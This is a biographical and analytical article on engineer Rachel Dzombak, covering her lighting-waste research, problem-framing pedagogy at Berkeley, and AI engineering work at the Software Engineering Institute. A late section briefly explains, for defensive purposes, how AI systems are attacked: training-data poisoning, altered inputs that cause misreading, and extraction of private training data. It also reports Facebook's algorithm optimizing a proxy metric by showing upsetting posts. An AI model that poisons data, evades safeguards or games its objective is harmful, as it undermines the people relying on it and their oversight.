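# Rachel Dzombak: from engineering education at Berkeley to AI engineering for defense

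## Career and institutions

Rachel Dzombak is an engineer and educator whose published work concerns how engineers learn to define a problem before they try to solve it, and how organizations can build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that serve their purpose. She earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and taught design and innovation there. By mid-2021 she was leading the AI engineering work of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Defense Department sponsors. AI engineering is the effort to make building AI systems a discipline, drawing on software engineering, systems, computer science and human-centered design.

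Dzombak's work is relevant to government use of AI because an agency can acquire a capable model and still get little from it. Someone has to decide what the system is for, who will maintain it and when to replace it. She had already encountered similar questions at Berkeley, in research on street lights and on technology for poor communities.

### Doctoral research

Dzombak came to computing through biomedical, mechanical and civil engineering, according to an episode of the SEI's podcast series *My Story in Computing*. For her doctorate in civil and environmental engineering, she studied what should happen to light-emitting diode (LED) products once their owners stop using them (Dzombak, 2017, *Harmonizing Technological Innovation and End-of-Life Strategy in the Lighting Industry*).

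According to her dissertation's acknowledgements, Dzombak moved to California in 2013 and thought about leaving Berkeley after her master's degree, but her adviser, David Dornfeld, talked her out of it. He also introduced her to Sara Beckman, later her co-author on engineering education. Dornfeld died during Dzombak's third year. Arpad Horvath chaired her final committee, which also included Beckman, Scott Moura and Heather Dillon. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, two Berkeley engineering departments and a gift from the company Core Centric Solutions helped fund the research.

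LED lights save electricity, but they take considerably more energy to make than older kinds of lamp, and they contain electronics and sometimes harmful metals. The technology was also improving so fast that owners had reason to throw away lights that still worked. Dzombak took products apart to see how well their design suited repair, reuse or recycling. She examined 17 household bulb designs and found that manufacturers' practices differed from what the literature on sustainable design recommends. She attributed this partly to their interest in selling more bulbs. She made similar assessments of street lights and of solar lanterns for developing countries, and interviewed people involved in buying, managing and disposing of street lights.

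The most mathematical part of the thesis asks when a city should replace a street light. Dzombak used a Markov decision process, a standard model for choices made repeatedly under uncertainty. The light is always in one of a number of states (165 in her model), which differ in such things as its age and whether it is working, damaged or broken. Each year the owner picks an action, such as leaving the light alone, repairing it, or replacing it and sending the old one for recycling, and the light then passes to a new state with a certain probability. In its usual form the calculation runs backward from the final year:

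V_t(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the light is in state s′ a year later, and V_{t+1}(s′) is the lowest expected cost from that point on. The sum is over all possible next states s′. Dzombak looked for the best ten-year policy twice, once to minimize the money spent and once to minimize emissions.

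To cut emissions, a city should replace its lights often, in some cases about every two years, because each new generation uses less electricity. But to save money, it should keep a working light as long as possible, because a new light is expensive compared with electricity. Landfill was never the cheapest option in any state, yet the interviews had shown that several municipalities sent old lights there because they saw no financial benefit in recycling.

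Some of these findings depend on assumptions. Replacing lights frequently only makes environmental sense if somebody wants the used ones, and the case for it weakens as the electricity supply gets cleaner, because a more efficient light then avoids less carbon. The cost figures are for a single light, but a large city might buy 100,000. Dzombak acknowledges all three points. The landfill finding seems more robust, and it concerns the organization that owns the technology more than the technology itself.

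She continued the lighting research after the degree. *Assessment of end-of-life design in solid-state lighting* (Dzombak, Padon and colleagues, 2017) has the same title as the dissertation's chapter on household bulbs. Dzombak, Antonopoulos and Dillon (2019) then estimated the waste from residential lighting by modeling several hypothetical types of buyer, from early to late adopters. They concluded that even high-performance lighting would send significant waste to landfill without recycling programs and better product design.

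### Development engineering

Dzombak's doctorate included a designated emphasis, Berkeley's term for a formal second field of study, in development engineering, which combines engineering and social science to design and test technology for low-resource settings. According to the Blum Center's *Deep Learning and Mindset Shifts in GPP Summer Study*, she chose it because she wanted to see academic inventions tested outside the university and believed that technology developed across disciplines and introduced with care can improve and even save lives. In her dissertation, she thanks Khanjan Mehta, who founded a humanitarian engineering program at Penn State, for telling her to go to graduate school.

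Dzombak explained her understanding of the field most clearly in an essay with Julia Kramer, then a doctoral student in mechanical engineering (Dzombak, 2017, in *Development Engineering*). The essay begins the field's history with colonialism and the aid programs that followed the Second World War. In the 1960s, Western governments gave technologies to formerly colonized countries and expected quick results, which mostly did not come. The "appropriate technology" movement of the 1970s responded by asking designers to start from the place where people would use a device. Universities took up the idea in project-based classes, particularly after the United Nations set its Millennium Development Goals in 2000 and funding for such projects grew.

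The essay's main example is the PlayPump, a merry-go-round designed to pump groundwater for a village as children played on it. Donors gave tens of millions of dollars for the project. Installers often removed a working hand pump to make room, many of the PlayPumps soon broke down, and where they did run, children had to turn them for hours to meet the village's demand. Engineering for Change, an organization that publishes on engineering for global development, noted in its summary of the essay that the PlayPump had become a cautionary tale in the field not long after its launch. The mechanism could pump water, but its promoters had not established how much water a village needs, who would repair the pump, or whether the old pump was doing any harm.

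Dzombak and Kramer acknowledged weaknesses in their own field. Universities reward professors for publications, so a professor who spends two years building trust with a community may look less productive than a colleague who spends them writing papers. Students leave after four or six years, but community projects often take longer. They also conceded that development engineering had no formal process for understanding the scope of the problems it was meant to address. Impact Design Hub, the site that first ran the essay, went further in an accompanying editorial. It argued that graduates of such programs work within a market system that directs the resources, and that clever devices will not solve social problems while the systems that cause them stay in place. Dzombak and Kramer partly addressed this objection by telling engineers to study systems of power and political history before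 designing anything, but the objection still stands because they did not explain how an engineer would change those systems.

Development engineering has since become more established as a discipline. Berkeley now offers a master's degree in it as well as the doctoral emphasis, and *Introduction to Development Engineering* (Agnihotri, Madon and Gadgil, 2023) is the opening chapter of a textbook on the field.

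### Teaching at Berkeley

After her doctorate, Dzombak stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral scholar affiliated jointly with the Haas School of Business and the Blum Center for Developing Economies. The Blum Center runs teaching programs on poverty and development, including an undergraduate minor in which students normally work with an outside organization. According to the author's note to her essay with Kramer, her task there was to reimagine the future of engineering education. Her PhD dates from the summer of 2017. The note appears under the date June 14 of that year and already credits her with the degree, although her dissertation's references include a web page she consulted on June 28.

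By 2020 she was a lecturer for both the Blum Center and Haas. That spring she and Vivek Rao taught a course on innovation in disaster response, which moved online halfway through because of the pandemic. In the summer she taught a replacement for the Blum Center minor's canceled field placements. She and three colleagues from engineering, public policy and business also taught Hacking4Local, in which student teams worked on problems brought by organizations in Oakland.

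### The Software Engineering Institute

Dzombak's next documented employer was the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The SEI's *Women in Software and Cybersecurity featuring Eileen Wrubel* describes it as a federally funded research and development center that the Defense Department sponsors and Carnegie Mellon operates. The US government uses these centers for long-term technical work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as well. A university, nonprofit or company runs each center under contract. The center may see government and company information that a normal supplier would not, and in return it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms for contracts. The SEI can therefore advise the military on software without having a product to sell.

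On July 1, 2021, the trade news site Executive Gov identified Dzombak as digital transformation lead at the SEI's Emerging Technology Center and leader of the institute's work on AI engineering. The article reported on a set of SEI papers on human-centered, robust and secure, and scalable AI. The papers came out of a national initiative sponsored by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The title slide of her October talk, *AI Engineering* (Dzombak, 2021), gives the same job title but places her in the SEI's AI Division. "Digital transformation" is a loose term that usually means changing how an organization works so that it can use software and data.

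She started at the SEI between her summer 2020 class at Berkeley and the July 2021 news report, unless she held both jobs for a time. No public source found so far gives the month she arrived or the date she left. There is also no evidence that she taught courses at Carnegie Mellon. The university operates the SEI, but a job at the institute does not by itself include a teaching post.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

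Some descriptions of Dzombak's career include a later role at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). The Pentagon set up DIU in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces, which had long bought mainly from specialized defense contractors. Olson (2026), in *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) 101*, calls the unit a facilitator between military organizations with a problem and companies that may have a solution. A project needs a problem worth solving, a commercial product that could solve it and a military partner committed to using the result.

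DIU does most of its buying through a process called a commercial solutions opening. It publishes a short problem statement, and companies have about ten business days to reply with a brief proposal. Between 20 and 110 or more may reply. DIU invites perhaps 5 to 20 to make a pitch and negotiates with a handful, aiming to award a contract within 60 to 90 days. Building and testing the prototype takes another one to two years. If it works, the military can order the product in quantity without holding a second competition. DIU can move this quickly because it uses "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules.

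The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has taken on more responsibilities. In April 2023, the Defense Department asked it to bring commercial technology into full-rate production across the military, as well as to speed its adoption, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. A December 2023 law made DIU responsible for coordinating other defense organizations on commercial and dual-use technology. DIU shares AI work with the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). According to DIU's *DIU and CDAO Deploying AI for Strategic Impact*, CDAO is responsible for common architecture, tools and policy, and DIU for bringing in commercial AI.

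By 2026, DIU's language had become more martial. Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, says the unit's mission is to "convert entrepreneurial products into tangible combat power". Its portfolios include autonomous warfare, the networks that link sensors to weapons, and a group named 10x, and AI spans all of them. DIU is also working on a long-standing problem for small companies, which often cannot bid on classified work without a security clearance and struggle to get a clearance without such work. In September, officials announced a contract model meant to shorten the clearance process for startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

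Dzombak's role at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has not been confirmed. No public page found so far gives her title, start date or duties there. As of November 24, 2026, DIU's leadership page listed its portfolio heads and several senior staff, but not Dzombak. This is weak evidence against the role, since such a page omits most employees and she could have joined and left before that date.

Dzombak has one institutional connection to DIU, though it is indirect. The National Security Innovation Network, a Defense Department program that works with universities and startups, funded a class at the Blum Center, where she taught. GovCIO Media's *DOD's DIU Realignment Charts Path for Tech Innovation, Partnerships* reports that a later reorganization moved the network into DIU and made its head, Cheryl Ingstad, a deputy director of the unit. The class funding does not show that Dzombak worked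 for either organization, and nothing in the reorganization involves her by name.

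## Problem framing in engineering education

The promoters of the PlayPump had a mechanism that could pump water, but they had not found out what the villages needed. Much of Dzombak's writing and teaching at Berkeley concerned how to train engineers to find out what people need before designing a solution. In *Unpacking Capabilities Underlying Design (Thinking) Process* (2020), Dzombak and Sara Beckman, who held posts in the business school and the mechanical engineering department, argue that engineering students get a lot of practice solving problems and very little deciding what the problem is.

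### The case for teaching it

Some engineering problems are routine, meaning the engineer recognizes the type and applies a known solution. To solve these, students need to know facts, procedures and when to use each. Dzombak and Beckman think engineers face a growing number of non-routine problems. An old problem may need a much cheaper solution, or a new one may have no existing solution.

Dzombak and Beckman divide the work on such a problem into two parts. Problem framing means working out what the problem is, by observing and reinterpreting a situation, before looking for solutions. Problem solving means generating possible solutions and testing them. Design courses teach both, but students often take one only as a final "capstone" project, and the rest of the curriculum largely neglects framing. Dzombak and Beckman quote Richard Felder's 1988 remark that engineering education normally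 involves only problems with single correct answers. Students trained this way want to reach a solution quickly, so their teams tend to cut framing short.

They propose teaching framing explicitly throughout the degree, alongside technical content. They argue that assigning more projects would not be enough, because students do not automatically learn the skills by doing a project. Some of their suggested changes are small. An instructor who would normally ask for a better plate to hold food and drinks at a recruiting event could instead ask students to identify what is difficult about recruiting events. Students could also write their own exam questions, or propose several approaches to a technical problem and then choose the criteria for comparing them.

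*To Frame or Reframe* (Beckman, 2020), a companion article for business readers, describes a classroom exercise that shows how much a frame can matter. Tina Seelig of Stanford gave student teams $5 and two hours to make money, then three minutes each to present their results to the class. Some teams spent the $5 on supplies for a lemonade stand or a car wash. Others ignored the money and sold their time, for instance by waiting in line at restaurants, and earned more. The winning team realized that its most valuable asset was its three minutes in front of the class, and a local company paid the team to show a commercial in that time.

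This is an easy case, though, because every team was trying to maximize the same thing. In most engineering problems, a new framing also changes who benefits and what counts as success.

### Four capabilities

To break framing and solving down into things an instructor can teach, Dzombak and Beckman start from David Kolb's theory of experiential learning, published in 1984. Kolb described learning along two axes. One is about how people take in information, and runs from concrete experience, such as watching someone use a machine, to abstract concepts, such as a model of how the machine works. The other is about how they process it, and runs from reflecting to experimenting. Crossing the axes gives four combinations, each with its own capability:

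- **Observe and notice** (concrete, reflective): students watch how people use a technology where they live or work.
- **Frame and reframe** (reflective, abstract): they look for patterns in what they saw and state the problem, perhaps in a new way.
- **Imagine and design** (abstract, experimental): they come up with alternative solutions and choose among them.
- **Make and experiment** (experimental, concrete): they build something and test it.

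Beckman and Michael Barry first published this scheme in 2007. Observing and framing make up problem framing, while designing and experimenting make up problem solving. A team goes around the cycle in that order, but working on a solution often leads the team to question the frame again.

Dzombak and Beckman then compare what design thinking, critical thinking and systems thinking contribute at each step. Design thinking is a method of innovation in which teams study users, generate many ideas and test quick prototypes. Teams often choose among the ideas by instinct, for example by "dot voting", in which members mark the ones they like. Critical thinking, the careful checking of evidence and assumptions, offers more systematic ways to choose. One is the Pugh method, in which a team compares each option with a common baseline and can go back to generate more ideas. Systems thinking analyzes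 a problem by examining how the parts and people of a whole system interact. Systems thinkers map the situation as each group involved sees it, while design thinkers often take a single point of view.

The paper ends with a long table of proposed learning outcomes. These are some of them, in simplified form:

| Capability | Design thinking | Critical thinking | Systems thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
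| Observe and notice | Ask open-ended questions in interviews | Identify one's own biases | Recognize how the parts of a system depend on each other |
| Frame and reframe | Challenge assumptions | Tell facts from inferences | Map the system from each stakeholder's perspective |
| Imagine and design | Generate many concepts, then combine and refine them | Evaluate the options methodically | Envision changes that would lead to better outcomes |
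| Make and experiment | Test rough prototypes and revise them | Assess the supporting evidence | Check whether a change has the intended effect |

The outcomes cover what to teach but don't include grading criteria. For example, "Reframe problems" is listed without a standard for telling a good reframing from a bad one.

### The cash-relief project

A student project from spring 2020 shows how the four steps work in practice. It came from "Innovation in Disaster Response", a course Dzombak and Vivek Rao taught to 23 students. Sixteen were graduate students and seven were undergraduates, according to *Project-Based Learning in Disaster Response* (Rao, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022), a study of the course by its own teaching staff, although the Blum Center described the split as even. Before the semester, the instructors met with five disaster experts from universities, industry and government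 and identified 13 possible problems. The students voted on them and formed six teams.

One team of two engineers and two students with legal backgrounds worked on cash payments to disaster survivors. They first asked how to streamline the payments while maximizing their impact. The students interviewed people at organizations including the Federal Emergency Management Agency and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. They learned that information from the public could help direct the money, but that targeting the right people was hard, and enrolling them and verifying their identities was slow.

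The team then asked how relief agencies could pay people faster by improving enrollment and verification. It proposed "biometric pre-registration", in which people in areas prone to floods or hurricanes would record biometric data, such as fingerprints, on a website before any disaster. An agency could then identify them even if they had lost their driver's licenses and birth certificates. In early May the team presented a prototype website over Zoom, along with a policy guide to the legal issues.

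The team saw support for its idea in the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law under which the government used tax returns to verify who should receive money. But the example also counts against it, because at least for people who file taxes, the government could use records it already had instead of collecting fingerprints.

Biometric registration carries a serious risk of excluding people whose biometrics a machine cannot read. The Red Cross's Solferino Academy cites a 2013 working paper in which the share of people whom fingerprint scanners failed to enroll ranged from 2% in Malawi to 10% of women in Chad. Newer equipment may do better, but any such system needs another way to pay the people it misses, including those who never registered or who moved to the area the week before the flood.

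The data can also do harm if the wrong people get it, and people can't replace a stolen fingerprint as they would a password. Aid agencies were already dealing with such problems while the class was meeting. Biometric Update's *UN agency hosts bootcamp to spur digital identity and humanitarian tech innovations*, about a March 2020 event, mentions a dispute over biometric controls that had threatened to shut down the World Food Programme's operations in Yemen. It also mentions the risk that refugees' identity data could reach the government of the country they came from. Consent is another difficulty, since the Blum Center said the team planned to "compel" people to register.

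The reframing may have made these risks easier to miss. The team first asked about the impact of the money, but its second question was only about speed. A system that pays 90% of survivors within a day and never pays the rest could look like a success by the second question and a failure by the first. Mapping the process from each stakeholder's point of view, as Dzombak and Beckman recommend, might have caught this, particularly if the stakeholders had included survivors who struggle to enroll. The last step is making and experimenting, but the team seems to have stopped after making the website, since neither published account of the project mentions a survivor trying it.

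Other teams in the course used framing to rule things out. One group, interested in using drones to fight wildfires, learned from fire chiefs and drone designers that batteries and the volume of video were major obstacles. The students could not do much about either, so they designed an app to coordinate public and private drones after the first hour of a fire. The team working on disinformation did not settle on its view of the problem until the last third of the semester. Spending that long on framing leaves less time to find out whether the solution works.

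### Hacking4Local and the summer study

Dzombak taught Hacking4Local with mechanical engineer Alice Agogino, public policy professor and former Oakland city administrator Dan Lindheim, and Steve Weinstein of the business school. ABC7 News' *Berkeley students come up with innovative solutions to homelessness and housing* reports that the class had 18 students and lasted 11 weeks. The students gave final presentations on May 2, 2019, according to the Blum Center's *Here's What Happens When UC Berkeley Students Try to 'Hack' the Housing Crisis*.

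The course relied heavily on interviews, at least five a week. The team working on affordable housing for the Strategic Urban Development Alliance, an Oakland organization, conducted more than 60, about as many as the whole disaster class did a year later. When the team presented its findings in March, guest lecturer Steve Blank, known for his methods for launching startups, pointed out that there were several housing crises and asked which one the students were solving.

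They chose to focus on longtime residents who feared eviction or worried that their children would not be able to live nearby, and they concluded that residents had too little say in development. Surabhi Yadav, one of the students, later proposed an app that would notify residents before a new development went up. Students could realistically work on this problem. But another team member, Erik Phillip, had noted that the Bay Area had added 722,000 jobs since 2010 and only 106,000 housing units. An app might give residents more influence over new buildings, but it would not do much about the shortage. Like the cash-relief team, this team made its problem manageable by narrowing it, but left out part of what made it important.

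The Global Poverty & Practice (GPP) Summer Study of 2020, which Dzombak taught to 22 students from 15 majors, gave students even more freedom, since their first task was to decide what problem to work on. They used a "ladder of abstraction", which restates a problem more broadly or more narrowly, to consider what their problem involved and why it mattered. They also mapped a person's experience step by step, such as a patient's experience of seeking health care during the pandemic, and charted the political, historical, economic and social forces around their problem. Dzombak had them apply the same tools to their own decisions, such as whether to return to school that fall. One group asked how to reduce disease in northern Peru. Conditions there are hard to observe over a video call, and the course probably taught framing better than it taught the observation that framing depends on.

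Dzombak had a practical reason to think that framing would matter more as technology improved. Easier tools let more people build things, so it matters more whether they choose the right thing to build. She told the Blum Center that the disaster course's sessions on augmented reality and data visualization would not have been possible four years earlier, because every student would have needed a background in programming and hardware.

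She also said the disaster course's training was "meant to prevent unintended consequences once students go into the workforce", not to produce new apps or companies, though it might. The class therefore spent much of its time on critical thinking, ethics, decision-making and teamwork. By that standard, a flawed student prototype can still be useful. If somebody points out its flaws, students can learn what can go wrong with biometric registration while their mistakes do little harm.

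### How good is the evidence?

Dzombak and Beckman's paper synthesizes other people's research. They propose a list of learning outcomes, which they call a draft, but do not assess any students. The evidence that curricula neglect framing is reasonably good, since several researchers they cite had found the same gap. There is much less evidence that teaching the four capabilities would fill it.

One reason for doubt is that framing may depend on deep knowledge of the subject. Pagano (2026), in *Case Study Introducing the Knowledge, Capabilities, Mindset Framework*, summarizes studies in which expert designers put more effort into the early stages of a project than novices did and built a richer picture of the problem. Although this could mean that novices should spend longer on framing, the experts may frame problems well because of what they learned over years of practice, in which case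 an extra week would not help a novice much. Dzombak and Beckman partly accept that knowledge matters in this way. They cite the psychologist Daniel Willingham's work on why critical thinking is hard to teach, and agree that critical thinking takes deep knowledge of a subject. This is part of their reason for placing framing exercises inside technical courses, and it is a better argument for doing so than for a separate course on framing.

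The 2022 study of the disaster course, which used Beckman and Barry's original version of the scheme, comes closest to a test. Rao and colleagues analyzed 52 reflection papers that students had to write at the end of the 2020 and 2021 courses. The assignment deliberately did not ask about technology or its social context, so students who discussed those subjects raised them on their own. One student had always assumed that the right solution "just slides into place", and learned from the course that good engineering does not always make good solutions. Another wanted to hear from disaster survivors and sociologists and thought they were "worth working with first", a view that the cash-relief project supports.

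The reflections show that some students left with the attitudes their teachers hoped for, but Rao and colleagues did not try to measure whether students had become better at framing problems. The study had no comparison group and no test at the start of the course, and the person who analyzed the papers had helped teach it. Students may also tell an instructor what the instructor wants to hear. Rao and colleagues waited at least six months after each course to analyze the papers, which reduces the risk of bias in the analysis but not in what students wrote. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

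The 2021 course also changed who first framed the problems. A federal agency worked with the instructors to define projects for the 29 students, as part of a national program in which students work on defense problems. One team worked with a Navy research center, NIWC Pacific, on how decision-makers share information during a disaster. A team member's project page, *Decision making for disaster response*, describes software that tagged spoken reports and placed them on a map. The student thought the team's focus on users had complemented the Navy's technical knowledge, but that people with more expertise would have to solve problems such as slow connections. Sponsors gave students much better access, and the class spoke with more than 130 people, over twice as many as the year before. But a team may find it harder to tell a sponsor that the sponsor has asked the wrong question.

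Even a large number of interviews has limits. Beckman warns that quick, structured interviews and small samples can lead design teams to unjustified conclusions, and that they miss much of what a researcher would learn by spending a long time with people. A one-semester course has little choice but to use quick methods.

Others have since worked on teaching problem framing, though not necessarily because of Dzombak and Beckman. Like theirs, Pagano's scheme treats framing as a capability that instructors should teach and assess, but he does not cite their paper. He tried it in a workshop at the University of Illinois, where students studied a Renaissance bookwheel, a rotating desk that held several open books at once. In their notes, the students moved from describing its surface features to naming the needs it met, such as keeping information organized. This is more direct evidence about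 framing than the Berkeley reflections, but only 11 students answered a questionnaire and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

Dzombak and Beckman did not know where in the curriculum observation belongs, or whether engineering schools should teach it in partnership with other disciplines. They also asked how instructors could assess these skills over a whole degree, and how to make students want to learn them, since students tend to resist the ambiguity. Beckman adds that in many companies, product managers are simply told what to build, and that a new frame adopted by senior managers often fails to reach the rest of the organization. If so, engineering graduates who are good at framing may have little opportunity to use the skill.

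### Other education papers and the 2020 talk

Dzombak has been interested in who studies engineering, and why, since she was a doctoral student. Before Berkeley, she co-founded a social enterprise that provided preventive health care in rural areas. In *Motivations of women participating in a technology-based social entrepreneurship program*, Dzombak, Mouakkad and Mehta (2016) studied women in Mehta's program at Penn State. They hoped that understanding these women's motives would help engineering and entrepreneurship programs, which struggle to attract and keep female students. Rao and colleagues later cited the study in discussing why the disaster course had drawn students from so many fields.

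In *Building 21st Century Skills through Development Engineering* (2018), Pierce Gordon, Julia Kramer, Agogino, Dzombak and Sophi Martin examined Berkeley's development engineering program, then a minor for PhD students in other fields. They compared the skills it taught with the "Engineer of 2020", an influential description of what future engineers would need, and argued that the program covered many of those skills and went beyond them in some respects. The paper appeared in a special issue that grew out of a June 2017 design workshop at Harvey Mudd College. Dzombak also co-edited *Solving Problems that Matter (and Getting Paid for It!)*, a career guide for science and engineering students, and created the website Teaming By Design with Beckman to help students work in diverse teams.

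On December 12, 2020, Dzombak and Rao gave a half-hour invited talk on their disaster work, *Innovation in Disaster Response*, at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The talk was part of a workshop meant to teach AI researchers about the practical difficulties of relief work, and relief workers about what AI could do (Gupta, Murphy and colleagues, 2020, *Second Workshop on AI for Humanitarian Assistance and Disaster Response*). Two of the organizers, Ritwik Gupta and Eric Heim, also ran a later workshop in the series. PrepareCenter's *Berkeley Disaster Lab academics mobilize AI solutions to confront climate change disruptions* identifies both as researchers at the Software Engineering Institute's Emerging Technology Center, where Dzombak was working by mid-2021.

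## AI engineering at the Software Engineering Institute

At Berkeley, Dzombak taught students to work out what a problem is before building anything. At the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), she applied a similar idea to government organizations that wanted to use AI. In her October 2021 talk, she defined AI engineering as a field that draws on several disciplines, from software engineering to human-centered design, to build AI systems "in accordance with human needs for mission outcomes".

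By that definition, a model can score well on every test and still be a failure if nobody can use it to do the job. But the definition leaves open whose needs count. A surveillance system might serve an agency's mission very well while harming the people it watches. When Dzombak and four others organized a symposium on AI engineering for March 2022, they wrote "stakeholder outcomes" instead in AAAI's *Call for Participation*, which leaves more room for such people. (AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.)

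### Why AI might need its own engineering

Dzombak begins the argument for a new discipline by contrasting traditional software with machine learning. In traditional software, a programmer gives explicit instructions. Engineers can break the program into parts and check each one, and the same input produces the same output. A machine learning system gets its behavior from data or experience. Its inner workings are opaque, and its behavior is hard to predict.

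*Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that learned to recognize cows by the grass around them. It scored well until it had to identify cows in other settings. No programmer had written a rule about grass, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading the code. Testers could have found it with pictures of cows away from grass, but they can't try every possible picture.

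The contrast is a simplification, because a trained model can also give the same answer every time it gets the same input. But engineers often can't predict how it will respond to an input they haven't tried, even one very similar to an input it handled well. Dzombak calls traditional software and systems engineering critical to building reliable AI.

### The sponsor and the start of the program

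In October 2020, the SEI announced that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was funding its AI engineering initiative and helping to guide it (SEI, 2020). The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department were putting more money into AI, but developers often deployed systems quickly, and others found them hard to replicate or verify. The SEI was to write a multiyear research plan and develop tools and practices with partners. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already recommended building up the field of AI engineering. A national commission on AI expected the initiative to help create a framework for testing.

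Dzombak joined a program that others had begun. SEI researchers Angela Horneman, Andrew Mellinger and Ipek Ozkaya (2019) had already published *AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices*. In the October 2020 announcement, Matt Gaston, who directed the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, named the goals that became the program's three pillars: scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered AI. Dzombak was teaching at Berkeley that summer, so she probably developed the pillars further rather than inventing them.

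The following July, the SEI made Gaston director of a new AI Division. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), SEI director Paul Nielsen compared the division's purpose with the institute's own, which the Defense Department had sponsored in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to software. Nielsen wanted AI development to move from custom, one-time projects to repeatable and reliable ones.

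### The three pillars

The SEI published a white paper on each pillar in June 2021. Edwards (2021), in *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*, lists three focus areas for each:

| Pillar | Aim | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centered AI | Work with, and for, people | Understanding the context of use and sensing changes over time; human-machine teaming; critical oversight |
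| Robust and secure AI | Operate reliably despite uncertainty or threats | Robustness of components and systems; design for security; testing, evaluation and analysis |
| Scalable AI | Match the size, speed and complexity of the mission | Managing data and models; algorithms and infrastructure; development and deployment across an organization |

Dzombak wrote *Human-Centered AI* with six others: Gaston, Jay Palat, Carol Smith, H. Barmer, F. Redner and T. Smith. The names appear on the paper in alphabetical order, so the order does not show who did most of the work. Her documented connection to the papers on the other two pillars is that she led the SEI's AI engineering work and spoke for it in the press.

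She explained the human-centered pillar in more detail in a talk with Alex Van Deusen, a design researcher at the SEI. In *Human-Centered AI*, Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021) tell teams to begin by asking what problem they are solving and for whom, what a machine might do better or faster, and what will not improve. They also ask what happens if the AI system is not used, and an answer of "not much" may be a reason to stop.

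They recommend that a team oversee its work by agreeing on ethical principles, such as the five the Defense Department adopted in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and checking the work against them often. Shared principles give team members explicit permission to question a project, which can be hard to do under pressure to deliver. The SEI also offered a checklist for this. They also point to the Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines, whose five authors included Van Deusen and Carol Smith but not Dzombak.

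Human-machine teaming means dividing work between people and AI systems so that people can monitor the systems and control the risks. Van Deusen and Dzombak want humans to be responsible for critical decisions. They also want people to be able to appeal, override and reverse any significant decision an AI system makes. Read strictly, this standard would bar an AI system from ordering an airstrike, because an airstrike cannot be reversed. They do not draw that conclusion in their slides, and they list the right level of oversight among the problems that still need guidelines.

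Scalability applies to both large and small systems. Dzombak's October slides cite OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold per year. They also mention the Black Hornet Nano, a military drone that fits in one hand. A defense agency may need AI that handles large amounts of data in one place and AI that runs on a small battery in another. It also needs to reuse data, models and infrastructure so that each office doesn't have to start from scratch.

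These aims can conflict. A larger model may be more accurate but too big to run on the drone. In a November 2021 talk published by Carnegie Mellon University, Gaston used the same pillar slide and listed accuracy, robustness, computing requirements and interpretability among the things engineers must trade off. The pillars help a team remember what to consider, but they don't show how much weight to give each factor.

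### How AI systems go wrong

To explain the security part of the robust and secure pillar, Dzombak used a system that reads road signs. An attacker can make it fail in three ways:

- **Learn the wrong thing:** the attacker tampers with the training data, so the system learns, for example, to treat certain stop signs as speed limit signs.
- **Do the wrong thing:** the training was sound, but the attacker changes what the system sees, and it misreads the sign.
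- **Reveal the wrong thing:** the attacker uses the finished model to work out information about the data it learned from. This would do little harm with road signs, but a lot with medical records.

Each needs its own defense. Protecting the training data does not stop someone from altering a sign on the street, and a system that reads altered signs correctly may still leak private data.

Dzombak also presented three causes of AI "incidents", based on 74 cases in a public database and a classification by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a specification failure, the system's behavior does not match what its designer or operator really wanted. In a robustness failure, the system operates unsafely because of its environment or inputs. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

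The altered road sign is a robustness failure caused by an attacker, but many incidents involve no attacker. Turri and colleagues describe how Facebook, hoping to encourage social connection, measured how long people spent on the platform and how many posts they interacted with. Its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset them. This was a specification failure, because the system was very good at raising the numbers Facebook had chosen, and better security would not have prevented it. A model that leaks its training data fits the incident causes less neatly, because it may be doing its main job exactly as its designers intended.

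The 74 cases show that hackers aren't the only risk an organization faces, but they can't be used to measure how often AI systems fail, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

### Advice for organizations

Dzombak ended the October talk with practical advice, on slides numbered 1, 2 and 11. The advice and the numbering come from the 2019 list by Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya.

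Their first practice is to make sure AI can and should solve the problem. A team should define the outcome it wants, check that it has suitable data, and then look for a simpler solution. This test could have helped the Berkeley students who proposed collecting fingerprints from future disaster survivors.

The second practice is to put subject experts, data scientists and data architects in the software team. Turri and colleagues give the example of a system that searches overhead images for vehicles. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, the user has more time to check each alert, and missing a vehicle may be the worse error. Data scientists can adjust the balance between the two kinds of error, but they need someone who knows the mission to tell them which matters more.

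Number 11 is to treat ethics as both a software design consideration and a policy concern. Turri and colleagues discuss a model for predicting whether defendants would commit another crime. It was about equally accurate across racial groups, but Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled as future offenders. Overall accuracy can hide such a gap because it counts false alarms and misses alike. If a model makes 30 mistakes per 100 people in each of two groups, it is 70% accurate for both, even if one group's mistakes are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly misses, which benefit the defendants. Designers can measure this gap and try to fix it, but whether a court should use such predictions at all is a policy question that a better model does not settle.

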